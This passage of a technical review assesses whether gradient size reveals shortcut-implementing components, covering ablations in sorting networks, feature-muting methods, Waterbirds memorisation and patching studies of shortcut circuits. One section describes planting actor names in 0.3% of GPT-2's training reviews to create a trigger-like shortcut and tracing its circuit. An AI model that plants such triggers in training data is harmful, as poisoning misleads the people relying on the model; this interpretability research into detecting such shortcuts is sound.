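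Ye also compared removing the high-gradient components of each sorting network one at a time with removing them together. Removing a single component lowered OOD accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points on average, with drops ranging from 10 to 73 points. Two networks that had sorted more than 70% of the longer lists correctly could not sort any after the joint removal.

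Removing all of these components lowered accuracy on long lists in all ten networks. If they had only implemented a rule that worked for short lists and failed for long ones, accuracy on long lists should have stayed about the same or improved. Ye now attributes the large gradients to redundancy, in which several early components do similar work that longer lists also need. The two-head example shows why such components can have substantial gradients even though removing any one of them has little effect.

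The results don't establish what that work is. Removing several early heads at once may disrupt almost any computation in such a small network, including a shortcut if there was one. The May version doesn't report ID accuracy after these removals, so it can't show whether the damage was greater on long lists than on short ones. A component could also contribute to both a shortcut and the general sorting rule.

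### What the fourteen-fold figure measures

Ye divides the 43.8-point fall from removing the components together by the average 3.1-point fall from removing one, and reports that joint removal does 14 times as much damage. The fair comparison is with the sum of the individual falls, because the ratio to the average would be large even without redundancy. For example, if four components each contributed 10 points independently, removing all four would cause a 40-point fall, four times the average.

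Ye's counts give a rough estimate of that sum. The ten sorting networks had 35 attention heads labelled as "Gradient Bloats", an average of 3.5 per network. If the joint removal covered all of them, the individual falls add up to about 11 points. The joint fall is about four times as large, which is still a considerable excess but much less than fourteenfold.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports enough detail to calculate both ratios for four heads in another transformer. The intact model scored 84.3% on the test task. Removing the heads separately lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, and removing them together lowered it by 69.2 points. The combined drop is 7.6 times the average individual drop but only 1.9 times the sum of the individual drops.

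Even when removing two components together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, the excess may come from the way accuracy is calculated. In the two-head example, removing either head lowers the score by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the effects on the score add up exactly, and neither head behaves differently when the other is missing. The joint removal has a larger effect on accuracy because accuracy stays at 100% until the score drops below zero and then falls to 0%.

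Large pretrained models also show this redundancy. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied how models answer questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many of the answers. In 85.5% of those cases, removing any single head left the answer unchanged, although it still weakened the model's preference for that answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so redundancy varies a lot between models.

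Ye makes the stronger claim that the components compensate for one another, meaning that when one is missing, another does more. Accuracy can't distinguish this from two heads whose fixed contributions add up, but the margin can. If the heads compensate, removing both should reduce the margin by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. Removing each of two first-layer heads on its own lowered the model's score by amounts that sum to 2.24, but removing both together lowered it by only 0.73. The paper also calls this redundancy, although it is the reverse of Ye's pattern. On average, removing one head lowered the score more than removing both, which suggests that each head's output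 is misleading without the other's.

The precision of Ye's accuracies is also a problem. The figures for the intact sorting networks and the joint removals are all whole percentages, as they would be if each came from 100 lists. At 70% accuracy, a sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which is larger than the average fall in accuracy from removing one component. Testing the intact and ablated networks on the same lists would reduce the error in the difference. But if Ye ranked the components using samples this small, random error in the measured importance may partly explain why the correlation on sorting is weak.

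Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how such an experiment could be better controlled. In GPT-2 small, Huang measured the log-probability of the correct word instead of accuracy, chose five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Four of the five were in the first two layers. Huang found only weak evidence that the heads mattered more for the intended task (copying words) than for arithmetic, and it became weaker in a larger run. Ye did not compare the removed heads with random heads from the same layers, so removing any few early heads may have caused some of the 43.8-point fall.

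### Depth and gradient size

Early layers often have larger gradients simply because of their position. A head in the last layer can affect the answer only through what it adds to the residual stream there. A head in the first layer also affects every later layer that reads its output. If the stream is *x* before a layer and *x* + *f*(*x*) after it, then for a stream with a single number,

gradient before the layer = gradient after the layer × (1 + *f*′(*x*)).

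If *f*′ is 0.4 in each of three later layers, the gradient on the output of a first-layer head is 1.4³ (about 2.7) times the gradient on the output of a last-layer head. The factor can also be below 1, so early gradients aren't always larger.

They were in Ye's sorting networks, where the second layer had the largest gradients.

| Layer | Average gradient size | Heads labelled "Gradient Bloat" (of 40) | Heads labelled "Hidden Hero" (of 40) |
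|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
| Second | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| Third | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

Much of this pattern follows from the definition of the rank gap. If the four heads in the last layer have the four smallest gradients, their gradient ranks are 1 to 4, and none of them can reach the gap of +6 needed for a "Gradient Bloat". A last-layer head of only average importance, with an importance rank of 10, would count as a "Hidden Hero". In the second layer, by contrast, a head of average importance can easily become a "Gradient Bloat". Dividing by the square root of the number of weights corrects for the size of a component but not for its depth.

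Ye also acknowledges that a component's position affects its gradient regardless of its importance. This weakens the case for treating large gradients in early components as a sign of shortcuts, since position alone could explain them. Comparing components only within the same layer would correct for this, but Ye doesn't report those correlations. Gradients also shrink with depth in the reversal networks, where they correlate well with importance. Early components presumably matter more for reversal, so the effect of depth makes the gradient ranking more accurate on that task and less accurate on the other.

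Ye takes the stability of the labels as evidence that individual heads have real roles. The last head in the fourth layer was a "Hidden Hero" in 7 of the 10 sorting networks, and two heads in the second layer were each "Gradient Bloats" in 6 of 10. But the heads within a layer start with random weights and are interchangeable, so there is no reason to expect the same numbered head to take on the same role in different training runs. The 21 "Gradient Bloats" in the second layer average just over 5 per head position, so two positions with 6 are unremarkable. Among the four positions in the last layer, the chance that at least one reaches 7 is about one in four. The pattern across layers is much more convincing than the pattern across individual heads.

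### Sorting without a planted shortcut

Ye's tasks also contain no known shortcut, which is a more basic limit. Nobody has identified a rule that sorts seven numbers correctly and must fail on ten, so a list of ten numbers doesn't conflict with a known shortcut the way a landbird over water does. The network may do worse on longer lists because training never required it to use the later positions, or because small errors have more chances to make the answer wrong. Either would lower OOD accuracy without any component implementing a shortcut.

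Ye's use of OOD gradients is also a limitation. A large gradient on the longer lists means that changing the component's weights would quickly change the loss there. Such a component could be a shortcut that needs to be removed, like the spurious weight in the two-feature model on conflicting examples, but it could equally be a useful component that works for short lists and needs a small adjustment for long ones.

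The May version leaves open whether the concentration of "Gradient Bloats" in early layers is a sign of shortcut formation, and proposes tracking the labels through training to test this. Tracking them would show when the gap between gradient size and importance appears, but the task would still need a planted spurious feature to show whether the gap is related to a shortcut.

### Evidence from pretrained models

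Ye suggests repeating the experiment in GPT-2 or LLaMA, but nobody appears to have published such a replication. Several studies compare first-order estimates with actual interventions in pretrained models, though they use patching rather than ablation. A first-order estimate is better justified than the size of the weight gradient, but its accuracy varies greatly.

| Model and components | Correlation between estimated and measured effects |
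|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model, layers | 0.946 |
| π0.5, another robot-control model, layers | 0.089 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 |

The robot results are from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026). The GPT-2 result is from *RelP*, by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), and the task was to work out which person in a sentence receives an object. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 by replacing the gradient with a quantity that treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants. This quantity gave a good estimate without ablating every component, whereas the ordinary gradient did not.

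First-order estimates of a component's effect can be too large or too small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) examined connections between components and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes a head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by its measured effect but 27th by its first-order estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and the curvature of the patched component itself predicted the error poorly.

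That paper also offers a way to find the doubtful estimates. The method calculates how quickly the gradient changes in the direction of the patch and compares this second-order term with the first-order estimate. If the second-order term is relatively large, a researcher can correct the estimate or run the real intervention. In GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. This would make gradient scores more useful for choosing which components to test. But it improves the estimate for one component at a time, so it wouldn't detect the redundancy in the two-head example.

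In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) ran the closest test of weight-gradient size in pretrained models. They scored each attention head by multiplying the sizes of the gradients on its query, key and value weights. They took the gradients of the overall size of the model's output rather than of the loss, so the gradients don't have to approach zero when the model fits its training data. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring head and recalculated all the scores.

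Guo and Sheridan removed about four fifths of the heads from a BERT model that classifies financial news, and its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.1%. When they instead removed the heads with the highest scores first, accuracy fell sharply after only modest pruning. They found the same broad pattern in ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, each on a different task. The results suggest that heads with large gradients are often important for ordinary accuracy, if the scores are updated after each removal. Updating matters because removing a head changes the gradients on the others, including any backup head that now performs the same function alone.

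Guo and Sheridan tested only on in-distribution examples, where a shortcut can be as useful as the intended rule. The sharp fall in accuracy is therefore compatible with the high-gradient heads implementing shortcuts, general rules or both. They trained one of their models, ALBERT, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that favours the word-overlap shortcut. A direct test of the hypothesis would be to remove ALBERT's high-gradient heads and use the existing HANS test to measure its accuracy on pairs where that shortcut works and on pairs where it fails.

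## Muting and pruning high-gradient units in image classifiers

Researchers have tested high-gradient units in image classifiers more directly by switching them off during or after training. Muting them during training makes sense if the features with the largest gradients are the least likely to work on new kinds of images. But in a network trained on Waterbirds, the channels with the largest gradients seemed to hold exceptions to the shortcut rather than the shortcut itself.

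### Representation Self-Challenging

Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), a training method introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2020, acts on the last features a network computes before its class scores. In a ResNet-18, these features form a 7 × 7 grid of positions with 512 channels. Each training step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to these features.
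2. Average the gradients to get one value per position or one per channel, and set the features with the highest values to zero.
3. Compute the loss from the remaining features and update the whole network.

In the main experiments, the method muted the top third of positions or channels in a third of the images in each batch. The trained network uses all its features at test time.

Huang and colleagues compare the network to a child who learns from a picture book that cats have chubby faces. The rule works for every picture in the book, so the child has no reason to learn about ears or body size, which would help with real cats. Muting the most predictive features forces the network to learn others. They show, under several assumptions, that the gap between the loss with muting and the loss without it shrinks at each step. The network therefore depends less on the dominant features, but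 these could be core features as well as spurious ones.

Muting can fail in a version of the two-feature model from the earlier sections. After one ordinary step, the spurious weight is 1.6 and the core weight is 0.5. Suppose every later step mutes the feature with the larger weight. The next four steps train the core weight alone and raise it to just over 1.6. The method then mutes the core feature and trains the spurious one alone, whose contribution to the score settles at 2.2. The core feature contributes only 1.6, so the model gets every shortcut-conflicting example wrong, although ordinary training gets them all right by step 10. Muting only a third of the examples, as RSC does, would let the core weight keep growing and eventually correct these errors, but the muted examples would still train the shortcut.

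A ResNet averages each channel of its last feature map over all 49 positions and multiplies the average by a weight for each class. The gradient of a class score at any position in a channel is therefore that weight divided by 49, whatever the image shows. Muting by channel removes the channels with the largest weights for the correct class, even if they are inactive on that image. Muting by position cannot rank the positions, because the gradient is the same at all of them. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) points out this problem and reports that the official code avoids it by taking the gradients for positions from an earlier layer.

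### Original results and later comparisons

Huang and colleagues tested RSC mainly on PACS, a set of about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. With a ResNet-50, RSC raised average accuracy from 83.3% to 87.8%. About 70% of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 70.6% to 83.4%.

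The choice of features to mute also seemed to matter. With a ResNet-18, ordinary training scored 79.9%, muting at random scored 81.2%, muting the largest activations scored 82.9% and muting the largest gradients scored 85.2%. When *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization* repeated the gradient-based muting with the official code, it averaged 83.1% over five runs. This is still better than Huang and colleagues' figure for ordinary training, but the gain is about two fifths smaller than they reported.

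The improvement mostly disappeared in DomainBed, a testing framework by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that gives every method the same search over training settings. *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance* (2023) lists ResNet-50 results for five datasets. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) used a ResNet-18 with DomainBed's default settings on PACS and on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.

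| Comparison | Ordinary training | RSC |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, PACS, ResNet-50 | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| DomainBed, PACS, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DomainBed, five datasets, ResNet-50 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| DomainBed defaults, PACS, ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| DomainBed defaults, VLCS, ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 75.4% |

On PACS with a ResNet-50, ordinary training did 2.2 points better than in the original paper and RSC did 2.6 points worse. Much of RSC's original advantage may therefore have come from a weak baseline and favourable settings. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports six-dataset averages of 70.9% for ordinary training and 70.6% for RSC. Its figures for the four shared datasets are identical to those in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*, so the two papers count as one comparison.

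*OoD-Bench* (2021) separates "diversity shift", where the test images have features that the training images lack, such as a new drawing style, from "correlation shift", where a familiar feature no longer goes with the same label, as when a shortcut breaks. A method gains one point for each dataset on which it beats ordinary training by more than the error bar, and loses one for each on which it falls short by more than the error bar. RSC scored +2 across the four diversity-shift datasets, with an average accuracy of 71.1%, against 70.5% for ordinary training.

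On the three correlation-shift datasets, RSC scored −1. It did worse than ordinary training on coloured digits (28.6% against 29.9%) and CelebA (85.9% against 87.2%), and better on NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles (74.3% against 72.1%). These differences are small, but muting high-gradient features did not help most when the spurious correlation changed, which it should have done if those features were mostly shortcuts.

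This is evidence against using the gradient to find shortcuts, though it doesn't show that the muted features were harmless. A background can activate many channels, so if a third of them are muted, the network may just learn to detect it from the rest. The four RSC researchers and Yong Jae Lee later combined feature muting with extra training on hard examples in *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022). They expected muting to help with diversity shift and hard examples to help with correlation shift, a narrower role for muting than the original argument suggested.

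### Consistent gradients

Another line of work treats parameters as more reliable when their gradients agree across examples. A parameter's gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) is its squared mean gradient divided by the variance of its gradient across examples. *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (2020) links a higher GSNR during training to better generalisation. That result is about overfitting, so it doesn't directly apply to shortcuts.

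In the first step of the two-feature model, the ratio separates the two features. 90% of the examples push the spurious weight by +2 and the rest push it by −2, so the mean is 1.6, the variance is 1.44 and the ratio is about 1.8. Every example pushes the core weight by +0.5, so its mean gradient is smaller than the spurious weight's, but its variance is zero and its ratio is infinite.

In *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) mute parameters with high values of this ratio during training, rather than protecting them. Like Huang and colleagues, they want the network to learn less dominant features, and they expect this to raise the ratio across the whole network. They compared three ways of choosing what to mute, within four existing muting methods, on PACS with a ResNet-18.

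| Muting method | Random choice | Largest gradient | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 79.9% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| DropBlock | 79.2% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| SpatialDropout | 80.7% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| RSC | 81.7% | 83.9% | 84.4% |

Both gradient-based choices beat random muting in every row. In the two-feature model, muting by the highest ratio would remove the core feature, while muting by the largest gradient would at first remove the spurious one. Both work about equally well on PACS, so the benefit probably comes from making the network use more features, whichever ones it relied on before. The comparison used the RSC code rather than DomainBed, so the gains may shrink under a standard search, as RSC's did.

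ANDMask, a closer opposite of RSC, updates only the weights whose gradients agree across training environments. It scored −2 in *OoD-Bench* on both kinds of shift, so relying on consistent gradients didn't reliably help either.

### Zeroing channels in a Waterbirds network

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Chenyu You, Haocheng Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. After training, they computed the gradient of the loss on each of the four groups of images with respect to each channel's weights. For each group, they then set the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients to zero and measured the change in training accuracy on that group.

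The largest changes were 11.96 points in the minority groups, where the background is misleading, and 2.15 points in the majority groups. There are only 184 training images of landbirds on water, so 11.96 points is 22 images. A change of 2.15 points is about 75 images if it occurred among landbirds on land, or 23 if it occurred among waterbirds on water. The channels therefore affected a larger share of the minority images, but at least as many majority images.

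These changes have no sign, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. You et al. report signed results for a similar experiment, in which they replaced the selected channels with small random values. Training accuracy fell by 3 to 12 points in the minority groups and changed by −0.4 to +1.8 points in the majority groups.

Removing a shortcut should have the opposite effect. You et al. conclude that the channels memorise minority images. This fits the linear models of Puli et al. and Bayat et al., which keep using a shortcut and memorise the examples that conflict with it. Memorisation would also explain the large gradients, since a network that relies on the background makes its largest errors on birds over the wrong background.

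Gradient size may not be essential for finding these channels. Choosing channels by weight size gave similar results, and the channels with the largest gradients usually also had some of the largest weights. The selected channels were spread over several layers in the earlier part of the network.

### Memorised exceptions or fragile predictions

Predictions for the minority groups might also be easier to change. The intact network correctly classified only 47.8% of its training images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land, compared with more than 97% in each majority group. Many minority images probably had margins close to zero, so a small disturbance could change the prediction.

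As a rough calculation, suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, centred to match the intact network's accuracies. If an ablation lowers every margin by 0.3 standard deviations, accuracy falls by 11.7 points on landbirds over water and 2.5 points on landbirds over land. These drops are close to the largest changes that You and colleagues found, so a disturbance that affects every image equally could explain changes of that size without any memorisation.

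Each group also had its own set of channels, chosen because that group's loss was sensitive to them, so the results for different groups come from different ablated networks. The results don't show how removing one fixed set of channels affects both shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting examples. Choosing channels by weight size avoids this problem because it gives the same set for every group.

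You and colleagues also tried two other disturbances, but neither settles the question. Replacing a channel with very small random values is almost the same as setting it to zero, so it should give similar results. Adding noise of the same size to the original weights of the high-gradient channels changed accuracy by less than one point in every group. Both disturbances affected only the selected channels, so they don't show whether disturbing other channels would have had the same effect.

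Test accuracy is more informative because removing memorised information should lower accuracy on the training images but not on new images of the same kind, whereas fragile predictions should change on both sets of images. You and colleagues report the following changes in percentage points, without plus or minus signs.

| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
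|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

The results for waterbirds on land fit memorisation well, although the change of 10.7 points is only 6 of 56 training images. The results for landbirds on water fit memorisation when one channel is removed but not when three are. The training figures are identical to the paper's figures elsewhere for channels chosen by weight size. The table is therefore evidence about channels with large weights, and only indirectly about channels with large gradients.

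Memorisation explains less of the effect when more channels are removed. Zeroing the five channels with the largest weights lowered training accuracy on landbirds over water by 20.7 points, or 38 images. The intact network's accuracy on this group was only 12 points higher on training images than on test images. If that gap roughly measures memorisation, the ablation also affected images that the network could classify without memorising them.

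The missing control is to zero randomly chosen channels from the same layers, with similar weight sizes, and compare the change in margins. The high-gradient channels should be selected using one half of the minority training images, and their effect measured on the other half and on new images. If these channels store individual images, removing them should lower the margins of the images used to find them more than the margins of the rest. A drop on all minority images, including new ones, would suggest that the channels help to recognise the birds. If zeroing random channels lowered the margins as much, the fragility of the predictions would be enough to explain the drop.

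### Training against a pruned copy

You and colleagues also built a training method on their finding. After 40 epochs of ordinary training, they fine-tuned the network for 20 more. At the start of each of these epochs, they copied the network and removed from the copy the 0.01% of channels with the largest gradients on a sample of high-loss images. They then made two altered versions of each training image, gave one to the full network and the other to the copy, and trained both networks to produce similar features. The idea is that the full network can't match the copy while it depends on the removed channels. A variant of the method picks the channels by weight size instead.

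The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs. ViT-Small is a transformer for images.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Pruned by gradient | Pruned by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

These gains are large, but the method also adds the comparison between altered images and replaces cross-entropy with a squared-error loss. With cross-entropy, the Waterbirds result for pruning by weight size was 71.3% instead of 80.9%, so more than half of the gain depended on the new loss. Squared error penalises scores that overshoot their target, much like the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues, so it could reduce reliance on the background without affecting memorisation.

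The result also depended heavily on the length of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for 10 epochs instead of 20 gave 55.0%, which is worse than ordinary training. You et al. didn't report a version that prunes random channels, or one that keeps every channel but makes all the other changes. Without these comparisons, the gains don't show that the selected channels caused the low minority accuracy.

### Mislabelled images

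Earlier work provides better evidence that a few channels can store exceptions. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images random wrong labels. A network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the memorised examples are easy to identify.

They then searched for the channels behind each prediction. At each step, they used gradients to find the channel that mattered most to the chosen image and least to a random batch of other images, and set it to zero, repeating this until the prediction changed. In a small ResNet, this took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the channels for a mislabelled image also harmed predictions on the rest of the training set less than removing those for a correctly labelled one.

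This search is more specific than the one on Waterbirds, because it penalises channels that matter to other images. It doesn't completely rule out fragile predictions as an explanation, since mislabelled images may have smaller margins and so need fewer channels removed. The channels were also scattered over many layers, and there was redundancy between layers. Maini and colleagues reset the weights of one layer at a time and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images alone. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels.

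Their gradient measurements resemble those in the parity networks. The mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths, and the two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was memorising. Each mislabelled image therefore had a gradient roughly nine times as large as a correctly labelled one. The balance condition from the parity study predicts this ratio when 10% of examples conflict with the rest. A large gradient from exceptions is thus normal during training and doesn't show where the network stores them.

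Maini and colleagues went further with example-tied dropout, a method designed to confine memorisation to channels chosen in advance. Some channels are always active, and each training image also has a few that are active only for that image. Turning off the image-specific channels after training cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

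This is strong evidence that training can confine memorisation to chosen channels, although ordinary training may not separate it so cleanly. The analogy with Waterbirds is also imperfect. A network that memorises a wrong label learns something false, but the label of a landbird on water is correct, and the core rule would predict it too. Removing such a memorised exception after training wouldn't remove the shortcut, but removing it during training could help by restoring the error signal that memorisation had eliminated.

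### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) look for the shortcut itself and change only one weight in a trained network (*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*). They treat the spurious feature as a class. For example, if a network uses a person's gender to predict hair colour, they copy the network and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise gender.

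They then score each connection by multiplying its total activation on examples of the feature by the total size of its loss gradients on those examples. A further factor raises the score of connections that are active for few classes but have large gradients for many. They replace the weight of the highest-scoring connection with a value calculated to stop it from helping to recognise the feature. They report results that match or beat those of leading methods, most of which change how the network is trained.

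Gradient size is only one part of this score, and the gradient comes from the task of recognising the spurious feature. A weight with a large gradient on the original task could equally help to recognise hair. The method therefore gives little support to the idea that large gradients reveal shortcuts when the spurious feature is unknown. A successful edit also wouldn't show that the shortcut is in a single connection, because changing one weight can offset a signal that many other parts of the network compute.

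## Finding shortcut circuits by intervention

Researchers who prune image classifiers usually choose channels by the size of their gradients or weights and then try to work out what those channels do. They can also start with a known spurious feature and look for the components that respond to it. This approach doesn't rely on gradient size, and it can show how the components connect to form a circuit.

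### From matched inputs to a circuit

The search has five steps.

1. Plant a spurious feature in the training data, or identify one that is already there.
2. Build pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature.
3. Patch components one at a time from one input to the other, and record how much the answer changes.
4. Trace backward from the components that matter to the earlier components that feed them.
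5. Ablate the resulting circuit and measure accuracy separately on shortcut-consistent and shortcut-conflicting examples.

Patching runs the network three times: on the original input, on the altered input to store its activations, and on the original input again with a stored activation swapped in. Path patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as an extension of this procedure, changes what a component sends along only one chosen route.

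Suppose a film review contains a name that the model associates with bad films. An early MLP layer responds to the name and adds 1 to the score for "negative". A later attention head reads that layer's output and adds another 3. With a neutral name, neither component adds anything.

| Activation patched in from the neutral review | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| MLP layer, all routes | −4 |
| MLP layer, direct route to the answer only | −1 |
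| MLP layer, route through the head only | −3 |
| Head | −3 |

Ordinary patching gives effects of 4 for the MLP layer and 3 for the head. Their sum exceeds the name's total effect of 4 because both include the route through the head. Path patching separates the routes, so it can show that most of the MLP layer's influence passes through the head.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that a proposed mechanism can fit every single-component measurement and still mispredict what happens when two heads change together. Researchers therefore need to test a circuit's components as a group.

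### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues follow these steps closely in their film-review experiment, in which GPT-2 learned to rely on the planted names of a "good" and a "bad" actor. They give the share of training reviews with a planted name as both 0.3% and 0.03%, but their count of 72 reviews is 0.3% of the 24,862 in the training set.

This was enough to create a strong shortcut. Across four training runs, a name that conflicted with the sentiment lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points (30 on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones). When 1% of the training reviews contained names, the models correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews with the "good" name. When only 0.1% did, the "good" name lowered accuracy by about 15 points in two of the four models and by less than 1 point in the other two.

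For the patching experiment, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the "bad" name in 200 positive reviews with a random name of the same gender and token count. They measured the change in the logit difference, the model's score for one label minus its score for the other.

Head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11) had the largest direct effect on the answer, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. All three heads are in the last two of GPT-2's layers, which are numbered 0 to 11. No MLP layer had a significant direct effect. Head 11.2 also attended more to the planted name than to random names.

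They then patched earlier components only along the routes into these heads. The first MLP layer had the largest effect, and many later MLP layers also contributed. This suggests that the MLP layers add information about the actor at the position of the name, and the late heads carry it to the final position, where it pushes the answer towards one label. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because it is based on the name and bypasses the context of the review.

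To see how much of the shortcut this circuit could produce alone, they ran the model on reviews with random names and patched in the "bad" actor's activations only along the path from the first MLP layer through the late heads to the output.

| Reviews | Accuracy, random name | Accuracy, "bad" name | Accuracy, random name with circuit patched in | Share of the effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
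| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% | 57% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 69% |

The circuit accounts for more than half of the effect in both cases, which is good evidence that it is part of the shortcut. The later MLP layers are an obvious candidate for the rest, because they also fed the heads and this test left them out.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used the heads to find shortcut words in the input. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, selects the heads that push the answer strongly and gives each token the score

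sum over selected heads of (attention to the token × logit difference the head would produce from that token).

They compared their method with LIME, which removes words at random and measures the effect, and with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Their method and LIME were about equally good at ranking planted names above random ones, and both beat integrated gradients. Their method also separated the two groups' scores more widely, and it needs only one run of the model. In a review without planted names, it gave its highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", a natural shortcut that the other two methods mostly missed. But a late token can collect information from the words before it, so a high score doesn't prove that the model didn't use the context.

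Disabling the selected heads cut the average loss on conflicting reviews from 30 points to 6. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from negative reviews with the "good" name, where it was still 11 points (down from 41). For positive reviews with the "bad" name, it was less than 1 point. The effects of the two names may depend on partly different heads. In one training setup, the three most important heads were 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6 for the "bad" name and 11.1, 10.6 and 11.2 for the "good" one.

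The heads also varied between models with different planted names. Head 11.2 was among the top three for three of the four "bad" actors, but the other two heads changed each time. These models all started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so head numbers are easier to compare across them than across Ye's networks, which started from random weights. The general pattern of early MLP layers feeding late heads was the same in all of them. Circuits were spread over more components when the planted names were rarer, so a weak shortcut may be harder to locate than a strong one.

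### Shortcut heads in larger language models

Natural shortcuts are harder to study because nobody controls how they enter the training data, but researchers can still build matched inputs. For *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "not" or "cannot". Models often complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", which fits the other words but ignores the negation.

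Six open-weight models chose the correct answer from two options for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts, but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. The models were evidently processing the negation, but something else was overriding it.

Zhou and colleagues then disabled attention from a chosen layer through the last one by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, above the 50% expected from guessing, so the ablation did more than make the answers random. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best starting layer for each model. The method also disables whole layers, so it gives little evidence about which heads implement the shortcut.

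*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a much more concentrated effect in a model from the Qwen family, which became less confident when a physics problem included a misleading cue. Ablating head 11 in layer 16 reversed the drop in confidence by 185% on average, while random perturbations of the same size reversed it by 2%. The ablation barely changed accuracy on held-out problems (70.0% before and 71.3% after).

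These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. But a reversal above 100% means the model became more confident with the misleading cue than without it, so the ablation did more than cancel the cue's effect. The result also didn't extend to every cue. For one other type, ablating head 11 and three other heads in its layer reversed less than 35% of the drop in four of five groups of problems.

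### A head that attends to text on X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, started with an attention pattern rather than a change in the model's answers. They examined all 144 heads of a vision transformer, which splits an image into 196 patches and gathers information from them in a summary token. On the first chest X-ray, head L8H10 (head 10 in layer 8) placed 34.6% of its attention on one patch of text in the top-left corner. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

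In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), the head gave the corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre of the image, where the lungs are. The first X-ray was an extreme case, though. Across the 123 images, the nine corner patches received an average of 1.6% of the head's attention each, or about 15% in total.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then filled in the corner with realistic tissue texture. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the 123 images and hardly changed in the others, so something in the corner had clearly been drawing its attention.

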